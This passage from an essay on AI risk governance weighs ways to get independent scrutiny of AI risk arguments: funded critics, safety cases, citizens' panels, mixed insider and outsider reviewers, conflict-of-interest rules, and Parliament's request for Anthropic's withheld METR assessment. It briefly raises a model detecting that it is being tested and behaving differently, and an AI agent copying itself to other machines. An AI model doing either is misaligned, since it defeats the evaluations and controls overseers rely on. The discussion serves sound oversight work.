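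Funders could also pay critics to examine AI risk arguments. Nuño complained that nobody spends years building the case against AI risk, and money could change that. Open Philanthropy tried a version of this in 2023, when it awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. Some of the winning essays argued that the danger was smaller or further away than the community believed. But Open Philanthropy chose the questions, and its staff judged the essays. A critic who hopes to win has reason to write what those judges will find interesting, and may avoid objections that would make the whole field look mistaken.

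A contest also lasts only months, whereas the community has had 25 years to prepare its case. A government could guarantee a few sceptical researchers five years' salary, whatever they concluded. The main objection is that people paid to find faults will find some, whether or not the faults matter. This objection is less serious if the critics must publish their arguments and the community can reply.

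### Engineers, psychologists and citizens

People who certify aircraft, reactors and medical devices have long experience of judging whether something dangerous is safe enough. They often ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. AI researchers have begun to adopt this method. Engineers from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices are independent of the AI risk community and would quickly notice a missing step in the argument.

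Their methods don't transfer completely. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and can support that figure with data on parts that fail in known ways. Navaie points out that alignment researchers have no comparable data and no complete list of ways a model could fail, and that the models keep changing. Unlike a wing, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

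Specialists in human behaviour could examine other assumptions. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show users why a system made a decision. Its researchers had assumed that explanations would help people work with AI. When others tested this on users, they found that explanations could lead people to trust the system too much and make worse decisions. AI safety researchers might have similar blind spots. Bo and colleagues also warn against adding human subjects just for show.

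Citizens' panels are the outside check most independent of the expert community, but their members know the least about the subject. The Cambridge board of 1976 still questioned biologists well. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents to discuss how Europe should handle AI. Such a panel can judge whether experts answer questions directly and which risks are worth taking, but not whether an experiment on a language model was sound. Whoever chooses its expert witnesses can also strongly influence its verdict. Letting the panel hire its own consultants, as Cambridge did, would limit that influence.

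### Finding people who know enough and owe nothing

Most people who can follow the technical arguments work for AI companies, belong to the AI risk community or have close friends in either. Most people without such ties lack the necessary knowledge, access or both. A government that commissions a review therefore risks getting an incompetent one if it insists on complete independence, or the community's own opinion if it insists on expertise.

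A review can use both insiders and outsiders. Suppose that a flawed argument is equally likely to contain a technical slip or a false assumption that everyone in the field shares. An insider has an 80 per cent chance of catching the slip but only a 10 per cent chance of questioning the assumption. For an outsider, the chances are 20 and 50 per cent.

| Reviewers | Chance of catching a slip | Chance of catching a shared assumption | Overall |
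|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| One outsider | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Two insiders | 96% | 19% | 58% |
| One of each | 84% | 55% | 70% |

The figures are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that, for a given type of flaw, one reviewer's chance of catching it doesn't depend on whether the other does. But it shows why an outsider who is a worse reviewer than any insider can still be the better addition. It also suggests giving the outsider a real say in the review, since an insider who chairs it could dismiss the question about the assumption as naive.

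Governments can also split the argument into parts and have different experts check each one. Computer security experts could judge whether an AI agent could copy itself to other machines, and economists could examine how quickly companies would hand over decisions to it. Neither group would need a view on extinction. A sceptic and a believer could agree on the tests beforehand, as in the adversarial collaboration that FRI organised. Checking the parts separately works poorly for claims about how they fit together, where long arguments often go wrong.

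Where insiders are indispensable, rules on conflicts of interest can limit the damage. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public research funding agency, when he accepted a job at Anthropic in 2026. According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, officials barred Clifford from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and from using ARIA's information to help the company. He decided to resign four days after the job became public, and during a short handover ARIA had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. METR disclosed its team member's job offer voluntarily, but a government that relied on METR could require such disclosures from every evaluator.

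Only governments can compel a company to show its evidence. In September a House of Commons committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists the committee's possible questions, including whether the law should require safety tests before a model is released. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact would need the consent of other governments, including the United States, which voted against the UN panel.

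The Commons committee had meanwhile asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment, and the company refused on 4 December. Writing for the company, White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason for not publishing commercial secrets does not justify keeping them from Parliament.

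The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators would still have to interpret any evidence they obtained. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. A committee would need advisers who could explain the possible readings, and at least one adviser should never have worked for, lived with or taken money from the people whose claims they are checking.
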